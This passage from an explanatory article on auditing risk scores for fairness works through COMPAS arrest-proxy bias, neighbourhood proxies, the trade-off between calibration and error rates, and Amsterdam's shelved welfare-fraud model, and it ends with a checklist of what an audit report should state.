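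The pattern for violent crime is different. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 89% of simple assaults had a Black offender and 26% led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% had a Black offender and 54% led to an arrest. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the data omit unreported crimes, so these figures can't be used to correct the COMPAS outcomes.

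An auditor who can't measure the bias can still report how much of it would overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. COMPAS passes this test for race when rearrest is the outcome. They supposed that some white defendants with no new arrest had in fact reoffended. If these hidden reoffenders made up 7% of white defendants, COMPAS could fail the test however they were spread over the scores. Even 4% could be enough if concentrated at certain scores.

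The same approach works for a difference between curves. Suppose that 51% of a group are rearrested and the score puts the group's log-odds 0.20 too high. If another 5% of the group reoffended without being caught, the true rate would be 56%, the log-odds would rise by 0.20 and the difference would disappear, provided that the records for everyone else are right. In a real audit, the auditor would relabel some of the people with no arrest as reoffenders, retrain the outcome model and count how many changes it takes to remove the difference.

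### Proxies

Leaving race out of a score doesn't remove its influence, because another feature can stand in for it as a proxy. In the first example, the recorded arrest rates were 30% for group A and 20% for group B. Suppose that 100 people from each group live in a city with two neighbourhoods, and that the neighbourhood itself has no effect on arrests.

| Neighbourhood | Members of A | Members of B | Arrest rate for all residents |
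|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 28% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 22% |

A model trained on neighbourhood alone predicts 28% for everyone in the North and 22% for everyone in the South. Its average prediction is 26.8% for group A and 23.2% for group B, so more than a third of the ten-point gap remains. Adding more features that differ between the groups could bring the gap closer to ten points. The 20 members of B who live in the North also get a prediction of 28%, although their group's rate is 20%.

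An auditor who knows both group and neighbourhood would find these effects in log-odds:

| Comparison | Mimic model | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | 0 | 0.54 |
| North rather than South | 0.32 | 0 |

If the gap in arrests comes entirely from policing, as in the first example, the score is too harsh on A, and the evidence is in the neighbourhood curve. Someone who looked only at race would conclude that the score is too lenient towards A. Tan and colleagues suggest that a mimic model's race curve can reveal racial bias even in a score that never used race, but in this example the curve is flat despite the bias. Their Chicago audit has a similar pattern, with flat curves for race and sex in the mimic model but not in the outcome model, so the flat curves don't show that the scores were free of racial bias.

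If the auditor's file lacks neighbourhood, the race curve absorbs its effect, and the mimic model puts A 0.19 above B. The same could happen with a legitimate factor, such as missed payments that the lender knows about but that are not in the file, if they are more common in one group. If missed payments predict default, the outcome model's race curve will rise too, and the two curves will roughly agree as long as the lender gives missed payments the right weight. A remaining difference between the curves suggests that the score gives too much weight to something unrecorded, or that the recorded outcomes miss something the score picks up.

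In the neighbourhood example, one could train a model with race included and then delete the race term, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. The neighbourhood curve would stay flat, and everyone would get the same prediction. American lenders may not be free to do this. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) write in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits the direct use of protected features in training a credit model. Lenders often can't collect data on race either, so an auditor may have to use estimates. Errors in those estimates would usually make the race curve too flat.

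### Curves and error rates

ProPublica complained about COMPAS's error rates, which a curve comparison doesn't measure. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders flagged as high risk, and the false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders not flagged. Equal error rates usually conflict with calibration when the groups reoffend at different rates, even though both seem like basic requirements of fairness.

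Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants in the COMPAS data. Suppose that there are 1,000 people in each group, that a score flags two thirds of the reoffenders in both, and that two thirds of the people it flags in both go on to reoffend:

| | Group with a 51% rate | Group with a 39% rate |
|---|---|---|
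| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 340 | 260 |
| Others flagged | 170 | 130 |
| All who don't reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False-positive rate | 34.7% | 21.3% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet the false-positive rates differ by 13 points. Chouldechova's general formula is

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the two error rates, p is the reoffending rate and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If p differs between groups and PPV doesn't, at least one of the error rates must differ.

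Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that are probabilities. If a score is calibrated within each group, the group's average score equals its reoffending rate p. Suppose that reoffenders have an average score of a in both groups, and everyone else has an average of b. Then pa + (1−p)b = p, so

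p = b/(1 − a + b)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their reoffending rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1, b is 0 and the fraction is undefined. The result applies to human judgements as well as to software.

Comparing curves comes closest to testing calibration. If a score matches the outcomes for every combination of recorded features, including race, it is calibrated for each racial group. It will usually have unequal false-positive rates if the groups reoffend at different rates, as even the age-only rule for COMPAS defendants did. So an auditor may find that the curves match even when the error rates differ. A calibrated score can also have curves that don't match. For example, a score that gave everyone their racial group's reoffending rate would be calibrated for each group but would ignore every other feature.

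One can also compare error rates among similar people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a COMPAS score above "low" were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. The remaining difference agrees with the mimic model's race curve and has the same possible explanations.

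Which measure matters more depends on how people use the score. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, people in the first group of the table who would not reoffend serve seven weeks longer on average than their counterparts in the second. The false-positive rate reflects this harm. Calibration matters to the judge reading the score because without it the same number means a different risk for each group.

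### A fairness test in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam had to choose between such measures for an EBM that selected welfare applications for investigation. The model had 15 features, none of them a protected characteristic, and the city trained it on past investigations. In 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It gives these figures for the first version:

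| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants were worth investigating, and because these rates differ, some of the measures were bound to conflict. The labels behind these rates are also uncertain, since the city admitted that deciding whether an application was worth investigating involved subjective judgement.

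The city chose the last measure, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. In training the model, it gave more weight to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less weight to the rest. In tests on earlier applications, this removed most of the gap by nationality. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also did not reduce the number of investigations, and the city shelved it.

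Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause for the reversal. It concluded that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. The theorems show that several kinds of equality can't all hold at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together.

Being able to read the model was of limited help because it had no curve for nationality. Checking whether its features were acting as proxies for nationality would require refitting it with nationality included and comparing the curves.

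### Adjusting an EBM

Other methods leave the training data alone. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* searched for EBM settings that minimise

(1 − AUC) + λ × DP

on the census income data. DP, the demographic parity difference, is the gap between men and women in the share predicted to earn over $50,000. The importance of the sex term fell from 0.437 to 0.140, and its rank from fourth to tenth, while the AUC barely changed, at 0.928.

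This is weak evidence that the model is fairer. The data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so another term could capture the effect of sex. The search tuned the greedy ratio, and greedy fitting can hide the effect of a protected feature in this way. It also tuned λ between 0 and 5, so it could reduce the penalty by picking a value near zero. A better test would fix λ and compare DP before and after.

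Franks and Miroshnikov instead correct a finished model by subtracting a weighted sum of simple functions. They choose the weights to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for bias. One of their bias measures is the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, averaged over all possible cut-offs. In the neighbourhood example, the gap is 60 percentage points for cut-offs between 22% and 28% and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036. They use the protected feature only to choose the weights, so the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's race to score them. If the original model is an EBM and each correction depends on one feature, the result is still an additive model that people can read.

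Setting the neighbourhood effect to zero would remove the whole gap. That is the right correction if neighbourhood is only a proxy, but it would discard valid information if living in the North really did raise the risk. A parity penalty treats both cases the same way, so someone has to decide which one applies. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the health score they studied needed a better outcome to predict, rather than a new statistical technique. Changing the outcome is probably the best first step wherever a better one is available, because a parity penalty leaves the model predicting the wrong target.

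### What an audit report should state

The entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register shows why a fairness claim needs a date. The entry lists Amsterdam's model as out of use. But even after an update in September 2025, it still included a claim from before the pilot's results that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

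A report on a comparison of curves should therefore include:

- the version of the score, the dates and places the data cover, and the number of people in each group
- what a high score leads to, and whether that helps or harms the person
- what the outcome records, what it is meant to measure, and how much error in it would overturn the finding
- which of the score's known inputs are missing from the file, and how large a missing factor the test for missing features could have detected
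- the mimic model's fidelity for each group, the fitting settings for both models, and whether another fitting method gives the same result
- every difference examined, with its interval, including those for likely proxies such as neighbourhood
- reoffending rates (or their equivalent), calibration and error rates for each group at the cut-off in use, with the reason for treating one measure as decisive
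- the explanations that remain possible, and the data that would distinguish between them

For example, an invented finding might read: "Among people with similar age, sex, charge and prior offences, group A's scores are 0.20 higher in log-odds than their rearrests support (95% interval 0.11 to 0.29). For someone with a 30% risk, this means a score of 34%. The difference would disappear if another 4% of group A had reoffended without being caught. The file lacks answers about employment, so we could not check whether they explain the difference."
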